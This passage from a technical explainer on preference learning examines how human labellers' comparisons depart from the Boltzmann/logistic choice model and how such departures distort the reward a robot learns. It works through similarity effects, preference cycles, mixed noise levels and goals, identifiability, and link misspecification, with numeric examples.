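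That is a serious problem for pooled robot data, where each person typically sees a pair once. It mostly doesn't affect the phone plan results, because the right answer was the same for everyone and individuals contradicted themselves. Differences in taste alone also can't explain some patterns. If 90% of people choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, at least 80% must do both. If those people have consistent rankings, they also choose A over C, so an observed share of 60% would need another explanation. According to Si, it would still need one if individuals made errors, provided that their errors depended only on differences in value.

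### Near-copies of the same route

Similarity causes a different problem when people choose among more than two options. Suppose two routes around an obstacle are equally good, one on the left and one on the right, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more routes on the right that are almost identical to the one already there, the model gives each of the four routes a probability of 0.25. The predicted probability of going left has halved, although the person is still really choosing between left and right. This follows from Luce's axiom, which requires new options to take probability from the existing ones in proportion to the probabilities they had.

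Bobu and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention test. Participants chose a route from start to goal on a grid with an obstacle in the middle, with instructions to keep the route short and avoid the obstacle. Because participants might also have preferred one side, a control group first chose between two mirror-image routes, one on each side of the obstacle. A third route went through the obstacle and served as the attention test.

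In the control group, 47.5% chose left. The other group, of 37 people, had the same options plus two more routes on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original right route. In this group, 41% chose left.

The Boltzmann prediction follows from the control group. The odds of left against right were 0.475/0.525 = 0.905, so if each right-hand route has a score of 1, the left route has a score of 0.905. With three routes on the right, the probability of going left is

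0.905 / (0.905 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.23

Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, which divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the total similarity between that trajectory and all the available ones, itself included. A bell-shaped function of the distance between their features measures the similarity. In the study's calculation, the left route counted as similar only to itself, for a total of 1, and each right-hand route had a total of 3:

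0.905 / (0.905 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.475

So in LESS the three right-hand routes share the weight of one, and the prediction stays at the control value.

| | Share choosing left | Chi-square against the observed choices (N = 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.41 | – |
| Boltzmann | 0.23 | 6.27, p < 0.05 |
| LESS | 0.475 | 0.72, p = 0.4 |

The observed share is much closer to the LESS prediction, but the first p-value is too low because the test treats 0.23 as exact, when it comes from a small control group. If the remaining 40 participants were all in that group, 19 of them chose left, and their share has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. With this uncertainty included, the observed odds are about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (p-value of about 0.08).

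The second p-value also doesn't show that LESS is right, since a small sample can easily fail to reveal a difference. Bobu and colleagues therefore calculated how wide a margin they would need to call the data equivalent to each model's prediction. The margin was about 16 percentage points either side for LESS and 28 for Boltzmann. Both models predicted that the three right-hand routes would be equally popular, but participants favoured one of them, perhaps because of its distance from the obstacle.

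### Why the correction disappears in a pair

The study concerns a choice among several routes, and most preference learning asks about two. If LESS measures similarity only within the pair on the screen, its correction cancels. Suppose a trajectory has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to the other one. The total is then 1.8 for A and also 1.8 for B, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A. Dividing both scores by 1.8 leaves their ratio unchanged:

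P(A preferred to B) = (exp(R(A))/1.8) / (exp(R(A))/1.8 + exp(R(B))/1.8) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B))

With a similarity of 0.1, both totals would be 1.1 and cancel in the same way. LESS therefore gives the same probabilities as the logistic model for every pair, including the two pairs with the cup. It doesn't predict that trade-offs cause errors, and the result from the grid is no evidence for or against the logistic model of comparisons.

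The correction would still have an effect if the program measured similarity against every movement the robot could make. The log-odds of choosing a trajectory with a total similarity of 3 over one with a total of 1 would then fall by 1.1. But a labeller who sees two videos has no obvious reason to rate one lower because the robot could have made many other movements like it.

LESS matters more when a person demonstrates a movement, because they are choosing from every movement the arm could make. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and checked how much the inferred preferences changed when the program compared the demonstration with different random samples of alternatives. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the logistic model from single demonstrations with samples of 10 to 100 alternatives,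 and there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When the program combined all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the logistic model. The near-copy problem could also affect programs that ask labellers to pick the best of several videos, especially if many come from the same robot and look alike.

### Choices that go in a circle

Models that divide the difference in reward by a distance still give each trajectory a single value, and trade-offs only make choices noisier. A person's choices could depart further from the logistic model if they followed no consistent order.

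Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes how a sensible rule can lead to intransitive preferences. For example, a labeller might put safety first but ignore differences in distance of 5 cm or less, and prefer the faster arm when the difference is that small.

| Trajectory | Distance to the person | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm | 10 cm/s |
| B | 26 cm | 15 cm/s |
| C | 22 cm | 20 cm/s |

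The labeller prefers B to A and C to B because, in each pair, the distances are close enough to ignore and the preferred arm is faster. But A keeps 8 cm farther away than C, so the labeller prefers A to C. The preferences form a cycle because the labeller decides different pairs by different features.

No reward function can represent this. If the labeller always follows the rule, the logistic model fits best when it gives all three trajectories the same reward. It then predicts an even split on every pair, with a loss of 0.69 per answer, even though the labeller's choice on each pair never varies.

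Tversky produced such cycles with gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, so small differences in the chance were easy to ignore. Of 18 Harvard students, eight showed signs of these cycles in a first session and came back for five weekly sessions, in which they judged each pair of gambles 20 times.

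One student chose the gamble with the higher prize on 75% to 85% of trials for each pair of neighbouring gambles. Since log-odds add along a chain, the logistic model predicts from these four percentages that the student would pick the highest prize over the lowest 99.7% of the time, but the student did so 15% of the time. The preference cycles were statistically significant at the 5% level for five of the eight students.

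In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intelligence, emotional stability and social skills. Among the 15 who passed a similar screening, 31% of triples were cycles, compared with the 20% expected from people who have a consistent order but sometimes waver. None of the students realised that their choices formed cycles.

These experiments show that cycles can happen, but not that they are common. Tversky designed the options to produce them and selected participants who seemed prone to them. Cycles were also less frequent when the gambles' chances of winning were farther apart. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did with the wider spacing.

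Tversky also proved a more general result that applies to trajectories with many features. Suppose people compare options one feature at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. With three or more features, their preferences are free of cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the size of the difference. A labeller who gives small differences in tilt less than their proportional weight must therefore have a cycle somewhere, though it may involve trajectories the robot never produces.

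It is unclear how often people's comparisons of robot trajectories form cycles. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning for language models, list cycles among the ways people violate the model and, like Tversky, say they arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. The survey supports this explanation but does not give a rate for robot videos.

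Cycles should be counted only when one person has judged all three pairs in a triple, because people with consistent but different orders can produce a cycle as a group. Even then, some cycles arise by chance. If neighbouring trajectories are 1 apart in reward and β = 1, someone who follows the logistic model exactly will give a cycle in 13% of triples, and someone who answers at random will do so in 25%. By the product rule, the model predicts that the two directions should be equally common, so the best evidence against the model would be the same person repeatedly giving cycles in the same direction.

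### Side, order and wording

If only the reward difference matters, it should make no difference which video is on the left or which plays first. We can write a preference for the left side as a constant b added to the reward difference:

P(left) = sigmoid(R(left) − R(right) + b)

The 60-to-40 leaning towards the left video mentioned earlier corresponds to b = 0.41. When the rewards differ by 2, a labeller with this leaning chooses the better video 92% of the time if it is on the left and 83% if it is on the right. Putting each video on a random side almost eliminates the problem, since the labeller then chooses the better video 87% of the time on average, compared with 88% for a labeller with no leaning. But if the program always shows the robot's newest behaviour on the left, it will overestimate that behaviour's reward by 0.41.

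Tversky randomised which gamble appeared on which side, which protects the results from the bias but doesn't measure it. The size of b for robot videos remains uncertain, but researchers could estimate it by showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found direct evidence that rewording a question can shift people's answers.

Earlier questions might also affect later answers if labellers remember the videos they have seen. In Shubatt and Yang's model, an option that people see but cannot choose can still change their decision. Suppose a labeller finds it hard to compare a fast arm with a careful one, but has just watched a clumsier version of the careful arm. They know that the careful arm is better than at least one alternative, but don't know this about the fast arm, so they lean towards the careful one even if the two are equally good.

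How the options are shown may matter too. Tversky suggested that people who see options one at a time tend to form an overall value for each, as the logistic model requires, while people who see the features one after another tend to compare the options feature by feature, which can produce cycles. By the same reasoning, playing two videos side by side might encourage labellers to compare speed with speed and distance with distance. They would then notice more easily when one arm is slightly better in every respect, but their choices could also contain more cycles than if the videos played one after the other.

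## Does one noise level fit every person and every session?

Fitting a single β to a whole data set assumes that everybody takes equal care and wants the same thing, and that nobody improves or gets tired while answering. Robot studies often pool 30 to 50 answers from each of 10 to 50 people, so all of these assumptions can fail at once. Each failure shows up in the pooled data in much the same way, as some answers that go against the majority.

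### Careful and careless labellers in one pool

Suppose two people have the same reward function and both follow the logistic model exactly. One is careless (β = 0.5) and the other is careful (β = 5). They answer the same number of questions, and a researcher who doesn't know who gave which answer estimates β from the share of all their answers that are correct.

| Reward difference | Careless person correct | Careful person correct | Pool correct | β implied by the pool |
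|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 92% | 74% | 2.13 |
| 1 | 62% | 99% | 81% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 73% | over 99% | 87% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 88% | over 99% | 94% | 0.69 |

Each person's choices follow a sigmoid exactly, but no single sigmoid fits their pooled choices. On the hardest pairs, the implied β approaches the average of the two people's values, 2.75. On easy pairs, the careless person makes nearly all the errors, so the implied β falls towards that person's value, 0.5. Two researchers studying these same people could report β values that differ by a factor of two only because one used easier pairs.

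Log-odds also fail to add along a chain in the pooled data. If people are right 81% of the time on A against B and on B against C, adding the log-odds predicts 95% for A against C, but the pooled figure is 87%. A violation in pooled data is therefore weak evidence against the logistic curve for individuals. The pooled curve flattens much as it would with lapses, except that the error rate keeps falling towards zero as the difference between the trajectories grows.

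Knowing each person's β helps most when people disagree. In the cup example, suppose the careful person chooses B, the slow version that stays far from the laptop, while two careless people choose A. The program treats all three as sharing one reward function, which is either cautious or hurried with equal prior probability. If it assumes β = 1 for everyone, it gives the cautious reward function a probability of only 8%, because two of the three people chose A. Using each person's own β raises that probability to 97%.

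### Measuring β for one person

β can't be separated from the scale of the reward, so comparing people's noise levels requires putting everyone's reward on the same scale. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) taught seven people five reward functions for moving around a grid of coloured squares. Each function gave every colour a reward, and reaching the goal earned a large bonus. For each function, participants gave five demonstrations and, later in the session, answered five comparisons.

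Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time and saw the two routes with the number of steps spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β for each person and each type of feedback on four of the reward functions, then used it to infer the remaining one. They repeated this for every function, which gave 35 trials, and compared the results with those from assuming β = 1.

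With demonstrations, the fitted β led to better inferred rewards (p = 0.02). With comparisons, it made no clear difference (p = 0.34), because people answered almost perfectly. It helped most clearly when the program could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values are probably too small if the test treated all 35 trials as independent, since each person contributed five.

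The study by Ghosal and colleagues supports using a different β for each type of feedback, at least when one type is much harder to give. It provides less evidence about differences between people, because the paper doesn't report the fitted values. Its comparisons were also largely arithmetic, so people might be less accurate when judging videos. For comparisons of robot motion, the pilot study by Basu and colleagues is still the clearest sign that β depends on the task. In that study, β rose when people also had to name the deciding feature.

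The value of β also affects which type of feedback is most useful. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β, even when β was the same for both. A demonstrator chooses among all possible movements, and a noisy demonstrator will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison limits the choice to two movements, which can be selected to differ in a way that reveals more.

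Estimating one person's β takes many answers. Even with a known reward and ideally chosen pairs, 20 comparisons give a standard error of about a third of β, and reducing the error to a tenth of β takes about 230 comparisons. The ideal pairs are those that the person gets wrong about 8% of the time, so they differ between careful and careless people. If the rewards in each pair differ by 1, the careful person in the table has an 87% chance of making no errors in 20 answers, in which case the answers set no upper limit on the estimate of β.

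One value of β per person may not be enough. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary with the situation as well as the person. A labeller might judge speed reliably but distance poorly. Lerner did not carry out the planned experiments on human data, and notes that with only one person, the program can't distinguish low reliability in some situation from a small reward there. Separating the two requires several people who share a reward function.

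### People who want different things

Labellers can disagree without any of them making an error. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, describe a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so other fruit may fall off. The top shelf has some space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys. People can reasonably disagree about which shelf is best, and a single reward function fitted to all their answers may suit none of them.

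In the cup example, suppose 81% of labellers are cautious, 19% are hurried, and nobody ever makes an error. Together they choose B over A 81% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.45 in a logistic model with β = 1. Doubling every feature difference leaves the share at 81%, because each person still makes the same choice. On a pair that differs only in speed, everyone picks the faster arm. The pooled choices therefore seem to contain errors only when there is a trade-off, even though no individual finds trade-offs hard.

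Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of labellers with different reward functions. Each pair answered 15 questions, with one of the two labellers ranking six trajectories each time. The program's typical error stayed roughly constant as answers came in when it modelled one reward function, but fell when it modelled two.

They then tested their method on people. In one study, 24 participants ranked landings of a simulated spacecraft. Before each ranking, the experimenters told them the goal was either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and hid this goal from the program. In the other, 26 people in 13 pairs ranked videos of a Fetch robot with the banana. Both studies mainly compared ways of selecting questions, so they don't show how often labellers' goals differ in ordinary data sets.

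Fitting a separate reward function to each person would not fully solve the problem, because each function would have less data and one person can have several goals. Myers and colleagues point out that a timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry.

### Why pairs can hide the groups

Myers and colleagues used rankings because comparisons of two trajectories don't always reveal the different preferences within a group. Suppose half the labellers have a reward function R and the other half have its opposite, −R. If the first half chooses A over B with probability 0.88, the second half does so with probability 0.12, and the pooled answers split evenly. This happens for every pair and every R, so collecting more comparisons can't distinguish these labellers from people who don't care about any of the trajectories.

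The Plackett-Luce model extends the logistic model to rankings by assuming that a person picks a favourite by Luce's rule, then picks again from what is left. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that pairwise answers cannot always identify even two groups. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, show that with two groups and at least five items, exact choice probabilities identify the groups except in special cases that randomly drawn rewards would almost never produce. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports both results, which are compatible because the first concerns every possible case and the second almost every case.

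Real groups can come close to an even split between R and −R, which is one of the special cases. If 55% of labellers prefer fast movements, 45% prefer slow ones and nobody makes errors, each pair that differs only in speed splits 55 to 45. Separating that from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 answers on one pair. The problem gets worse with more groups. In a simulated test in *MoPLEx* (2026), a paper on language models, a program that used only pairwise answers recovered three or four groups no better than guessing.

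Rankings help distinguish disagreement from indifference because they show which preferences are held together. If half the labellers strongly prefer A to B to C and the other half strongly prefer the reverse, most rankings will be one of these two orders, whereas indifferent labellers would produce all six orders equally often. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that full rankings of four or more items always identify two groups.

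Recording who gave each answer also helps. Zhang and colleagues assume anonymous answers, but if the same person is known to have preferred A to B and B to C, those two answers provide some of the information in a ranking.

### What a second answer can show

Asking the same question twice can distinguish between these explanations and also identify slips. In each population below, 81% of all answers about one pair of trajectories favour B. The table shows how often two answers about that pair agree.

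| Population | Same person asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same reward and the same β | 69% | 69% |
| Same reward, half with β = 0.5 and half with β = 5 | 76% | 69% |
| 81% want B, 19% want A, no errors | 100% | 69% |
| Everyone has β = 0.5 early in the session and β = 5 later | 62% if asked once early and once late | 69% |

Agreement between different people is the same in every row, so it can't show why they disagree. Researchers can find out by repeating a few questions for each person.

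### Practice and fatigue

A labeller may become more accurate after learning what to look for, or less accurate after watching many similar videos. There is little direct evidence of either effect in comparisons of robot trajectories. Lerner notes that answers are no longer independent if people become more proficient while giving them, but does not measure whether they do. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, every participant gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons. Participants could practise both beforehand and take breaks, but practice or tiredness could still explain part of the difference between the two types of feedback.

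People can make more errors later in a session without being tired. Many programs choose later questions based on earlier answers, and these questions may be harder. When the robot trains between questions, as in the study by Christiano and colleagues, its later clips may also be more alike. Either change would increase errors even if β stayed the same.

To measure fatigue, researchers could teach people a reward and place pairs with the same reward difference at random points in the session. If β fell from 1 to 0.5, the error rate on pairs whose rewards differ by 2 would rise from 12% to 27%. Measuring that rise as two standard errors above zero takes about 54 answers early in the session and 54 late. That is more than most participants in these studies gave in total, but ten people who each answered six of these questions early and six late would be enough.

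What people want may also change. A labeller who has just seen the arm nearly spill the coffee might give more weight to keeping the cup level. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences change and depend on context. A model with a single reward function and a varying β would wrongly represent a change in preferences as a change in how carefully people choose.

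### Errors that repeat

Independent errors average out as answers accumulate, but the errors of a labeller who misunderstands the task don't. Suppose one person in ten thinks the arm should pass close to the laptop. If a hundred people give one answer each, this misunderstanding will affect about ten answers, but if one person gives all hundred, there is a 10% chance that it will affect every answer.

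If the correlation between any two of a person's errors is only 0.1, then by a standard formula from survey statistics, 40 answers from that person are as informative as about 8 independent ones for estimating an average error rate. Asking that person more questions can never raise the equivalent number above 10. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking the same people more questions, but it doesn't help with errors that everybody shares, for example if the camera angle makes the gap between cup and laptop look wider than it is.

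Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, studied repeated errors in people's actions, not in their comparisons. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that is given the person's preference for a short walk still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the four earlier choices as unrelated errors.

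Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation, and that policies with a higher expected reward are exponentially more likely. Each observed action is then evidence about the policy, so the model learns to predict route A. They tested the model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, and it predicted people's actions far more accurately than the Boltzmann model and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. A similar model of comparisons could assume that each labeller has a lasting way of judging videos, but the Overcooked result doesn't show that this would fit their answers.

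Laidlaw and Dragan also assume that the reward is known, whereas preference learning has to infer it. A program that doesn't know why the person walks would reasonably conclude from four days on route A that the person likes that route, perhaps for the view. Likewise, a labeller's repeated error looks like a preference. Tan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that favouring simpler explanations does not solve this problem. Without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits a person who is trying to get the opposite of what they want.

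Asking people about a reward function they have been taught can reveal some of their repeated errors, but a correction learned this way may not apply when they judge by their own goals. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the β that best fitted short-sighted demonstrators was similar across reward functions. The best-fitting β varied much more for demonstrators who overestimated their chances of a good outcome, so a value measured with one reward function predicted poorly the value for another.

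## What reward is learned when the model is wrong?

A program that assumes the wrong choice model still produces a reward function, and parts of it may be correct. If people choose trajectory B over A more than half the time, B has the higher reward under any model in which the probability of choosing B rises with the reward difference and is one half when the rewards are equal. The size of the difference depends on both how often people choose B and which model the program assumes. If they choose B 88% of the time, the logistic model with β = 1 gives a difference of 2, and another model could give a different number.

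### Why the program needs people to make errors

A robot needs only the order of the rewards to pick the best of several trajectories whose outcomes are certain. It also needs their magnitudes when an action may turn out well or badly, or when it adds up rewards over many steps.

Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that can play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a risk that wins half the time and otherwise brings a reward of −10. If a win brings 11, the risk is worth 0.5 on average and the robot should take it, but if a win brings 9, the risk is worth −0.5 and the robot should play safe. In both cases, a labeller who judges by summed reward and never errs prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. The program therefore gets the same answers whether a win brings 11 or 9, no matter how many it collects.

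Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if unlimited answers, covering every pair of segments of a given length, always lead to a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The example proves that the partial return model is not identifiable when people answer without errors.

A second proof does not depend on randomness in people's answers. In a version with simple numbers, a robot can leave a room by one difficult step with a reward of −3, or by two easy steps with a reward of −1 each. The easy route is better, with a total of −2. If the easy steps had a reward of −2 each, the difficult step would be better. Errorless answers about single steps can't distinguish these cases, because an easy step beats a difficult one in both.

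In theory, the labeller's errors supply the missing information. In the first example, with β = 1, a labeller would choose the safe result over the win once in about 60,000 answers if a win is worth 11, and once in about 8,000 if it is worth 9. But the program can use this difference only if it has the right curve and a very large number of answers. If the labeller also answers 10% of questions at random, the error rate is 5% in both cases, which makes 11 and 9 almost impossible to tell apart.

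Economists make a similar distinction between ordinal utility, which only ranks outcomes, and cardinal utility, which also measures the gaps between them. They can learn the ranking from people's choices between guaranteed outcomes, but they use choices between gambles to measure the gaps. Someone who compares two videos is choosing between guaranteed outcomes, so the program has to infer the gaps from the error rate instead.

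The regret model avoids the problem because it scores the decision to take the risk. A labeller who goes by regret prefers the safe clip if a win is worth 9, but if a win is worth 11, prefers both clips of the risky action, even the one that ends in a loss. Knox and colleagues prove that regret is identifiable with or without errors. The theorem assumes that people answer by regret, which the participants in the delivery study did only partly.

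### A constant added to every step

Another theorem by Knox and colleagues shows that adding a constant to the reward for every step can reverse the best behaviour in a task that ends at a goal, even though it doesn't change any answers about segments of equal length. The delivery van that learned never to arrive was an example. The theorem holds even if people make errors exactly as the logistic model predicts.

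The constant is harmless if every run lasts equally long, since it then raises every behaviour's total by the same amount. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of why researchers often make every run the same length.

Comparisons of single steps also can't determine the discount factor, which many programs use to make each later reward count for less. Suppose a robot can have a reward of 1 now or 2 one step later. With a factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.8 and the robot should wait, but with a factor of 0.4, it is worth 0.8 and the robot should take the reward now. People's answers about single steps are the same for both factors, so the program has to get the factor from somewhere else.

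### How random answers distort the learned values

Fitting the wrong curve can also produce wrong reward magnitudes. Suppose people compare a modest trajectory and a good trajectory, each only with a reference trajectory. The modest one's true reward is 1 higher than the reference's, and the good one's is 4 higher. People follow the logistic model with β = 1, except that they answer 10% of the questions at random. The program fits the plain logistic model, which doesn't account for the random answers.

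People choose the modest trajectory over the reference with probability 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708, and the good one with probability 0.9 × 0.982 + 0.05 = 0.934. With unlimited answers, the program infers rewards of 0.89 and 2.65, the log-odds of these probabilities.

The learned rewards rank the trajectories correctly, but the good trajectory's reward is now only 3 times the modest one's instead of 4 times. Suppose the robot can either follow the modest trajectory or take a gamble with a 30% chance of the good one and otherwise the reference. The gamble's true expected reward is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than the modest trajectory's reward of 1. Under the learned rewards, the gamble's expected reward is 0.3 × 2.65 = 0.79, which is less than the modest trajectory's 0.89, so the robot wrongly chooses the modest trajectory. Changing β would not help, because it multiplies both learned rewards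 by the same factor.

The learned reward can also rank totals in the wrong order. If the robot could carry out the modest trajectory three times in the time the good one takes, the true totals would be 3 for the three modest runs and 4 for the good one. The learned totals are 2.66 and 2.65, which slightly favor repeating the modest trajectory.

The distortion grows with the size of the difference.

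| True difference from the reference | Learned difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 2.94 |

The learned difference in reward never exceeds 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, however large the true difference is. This cap is dangerous when one of the outcomes is a serious accident. Suppose a scrape is truly 4 worse than the reference and a serious crash is 40 worse. The program learns −2.65 for the scrape and −2.94 for the crash. If the robot must choose between a certain scrape and a 50% chance of a crash, it risks the crash, because the expected learned reward is −1.47 for the risk and −2.65 for the scrape. The true values are −20 for the risk and −4 for the scrape.

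Even the order of the learned rewards was correct only because people compared both trajectories with the same reference. Suppose one trajectory is truly 5 better than the reference, and people compare it only with the reference. The program learns a difference of 2.82. Another trajectory is truly 4 better than the reference, but people compare it only with an intermediate trajectory that is itself 2 better than the reference. The program learns 1.68 for each gap of 2 and adds them up to 3.36, so the worse trajectory gets the higher reward.

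*Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes a similar split between order and magnitude when the true curve is a straight line but the learning program assumes a logistic one. In this case, programs that learn a reward, directly or indirectly, end up with one that differs from the true reward. A method called ZPG instead estimates the difference in value between two versions of the robot's behaviour. It gets the sign of this difference right but the size wrong, so it adjusts the behaviour in a useful direction but by the wrong amount.

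### When a wrong curve does no harm

In the example with random answers, each trajectory had its own value, so the program could shrink the 4 by more than the 1. A linear reward is less flexible because the same few weights have to account for every pair, and this can protect it from such uneven shrinking. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) studies models fitted with the wrong link function, which is the curve relating a weighted sum to the outcome. Under certain conditions, the fitted weights approach the true weights multiplied by a single number.

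For comparisons, the weighted sum is the reward difference. If people's answers depend on the features only through this difference, and the conditions hold, the program learns the true weights multiplied by a common factor. For example, it might learn (0.8, 2.4) for a cautious person whose true weights are (1, 3). The factor doesn't change the order of trajectories or of gambles between them, so ten per cent random answers would not affect the robot's decisions in this case.

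The main condition is that, among the pairs people see with the same reward difference, the average difference in each feature must be a linear function of that reward difference. This holds whatever the reward weights are if the feature differences have an elliptical distribution, such as a joint normal distribution.

An example with two features, speed and distance, shows why symmetry helps. We can plot each pair of trajectories as a point whose coordinates are the differences in speed and distance, and draw a line through the origin in the direction of the true weights. Mirroring a point in that line doesn't change its reward difference, so people answer the mirrored pair just as they answer the original. If the points form a round cloud, mirroring all of them therefore leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The best-fitting weights must then be their own mirror image, so they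 lie on the line. The same argument works for an elliptical cloud, because rescaling and combining the features can make it round.

The result does not apply if people find pairs with trade-offs harder to compare than pairs without them, because their answers then depend on the individual features as well as on the reward difference. It also does not cover rewards that a neural network computes from raw states, since these are not linear in a fixed set of features.

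### How chosen questions break the symmetry

There is little reason to expect an elliptical cloud of feature differences when a program selects the questions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) constructs pairs that differ in only one or two features, on the hypothesis that people can judge them more reliably, so the feature differences lie on a few lines and planes. It uses the disagreement among ten models to estimate how uncertain each answer is, and fits a single linear reward with cross-entropy loss.

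Suppose a program asks the cautious person only about pairs that differ by one unit of speed or one unit of distance. The reward differences are 1 and 3, and the program infers each weight separately from the share of correct answers.

| How people really answer | Learned weight on speed | Learned weight on distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 0.89 | 2.28 | 2.6 |
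| Normal errors | 0.95 | 3.20 | 3.4 |

Random answers lead the model to underestimate the importance of distance, while normally distributed errors lead it to overestimate it. With the weights in the second row, the robot would prefer a trajectory in which the arm moves 28 cm/s faster but passes 10 cm closer. This trade raises the learned reward by 0.2 but lowers the true reward by the same amount.

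Showing the videos in random order does not restore the condition, because it only makes every feature difference as likely as its opposite, which is already true of the pairs in the table. Methods that choose each question based on earlier answers, like those of Sadigh and colleagues, complicate this further because the mix of questions changes with the program's estimate of the weights.

Li and Duan's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an uneven set of questions doesn't always lead to wrong weights. If the program had chosen pairs with equal reward differences, such as three units of speed against one unit of distance, both learned weights would have shrunk by the same factor. But to choose such pairs reliably, the program would already need the ratio it is meant to estimate.

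The experiment in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* cannot reveal this bias if its simulated labellers' answers follow the same logistic formula that the program fits. Testing for the bias would require labellers whose answers follow a different formula.

### What pairwise answers recover when no reward fits

With random answers, a true reward existed, but the program inferred it incorrectly. If people's choices form a cycle or otherwise violate the product rule for triples, no reward function can reproduce them through the logistic formula. The program will still find the reward function that fits best. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies that function.

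Pukdee and colleagues show that an exact fit exists if and only if the choices within each pair follow Luce's rule. Drawing the winner and the loser of each pair independently, from two separate sources, guarantees this. The reward of an option is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The guarantee no longer holds if each winner is an edited version of the loser, as it might be when a robotics team pairs every trajectory with a slightly corrected copy. Pukdee and colleagues treat such dependence as a warning sign.

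If no logistic model matches people's choice probabilities exactly, the program approaches the one that comes closest, as measured by relative entropy averaged over pairs. Each pair is weighted by how often people compare it, so the learned reward depends on which pairs people are asked to compare as well as on what they want.

We can see this by adding a third comparison to the example with 10% random answers, between the good trajectory and the modest one. The true difference in reward is 3, so people choose the good one 91% of the time, which implies a learned difference of 2.28. But the two comparisons with the reference imply a difference of 2.65 − 0.89 = 1.76. No set of rewards matches all three comparisons, so the learned rewards are a compromise.

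| How often people compare the two directly | Learned reward, modest | Learned reward, good | 30% chance of the good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.89 | 2.65 | 0.79 |
| A tenth as often as each other pair | 0.86 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| As often as each other pair | 0.81 | 2.92 | 0.88 |

The robot wrongly prefers the modest trajectory to the gamble in the first two rows but correctly prefers the gamble in the third, although the people and their error rates are the same in all three.

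Cyclic preferences have a stronger effect. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If the program asks about all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three trajectories the same reward. If it asks about A and B ten times as often as about each of the other pairs, the best fit gives A a reward 0.57 higher than C's, and C a reward 0.57 higher than B's. The program then predicts that people will choose A over C 64% of the time, when they choose C 80% of the time. If it had asked mostly about B and C instead, the best fit would have given B the highest reward.

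Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with 16 items. They changed a set of logistic choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them exactly, but the closest logistic reward stayed the same. They then trained a neural network on the original and changed versions.

| Comparisons | Error in the reward, logistic data | Error in the reward, changed data | Error in choice probabilities, logistic data | Error in choice probabilities, changed data |
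|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned reward approached the predicted target about equally well in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities stayed further from the truth in the changed data. This confirms the prediction about which reward the fit approaches. Because the experiment was designed to keep that target the same, it does not show that violating the model does no harm to the learned reward.

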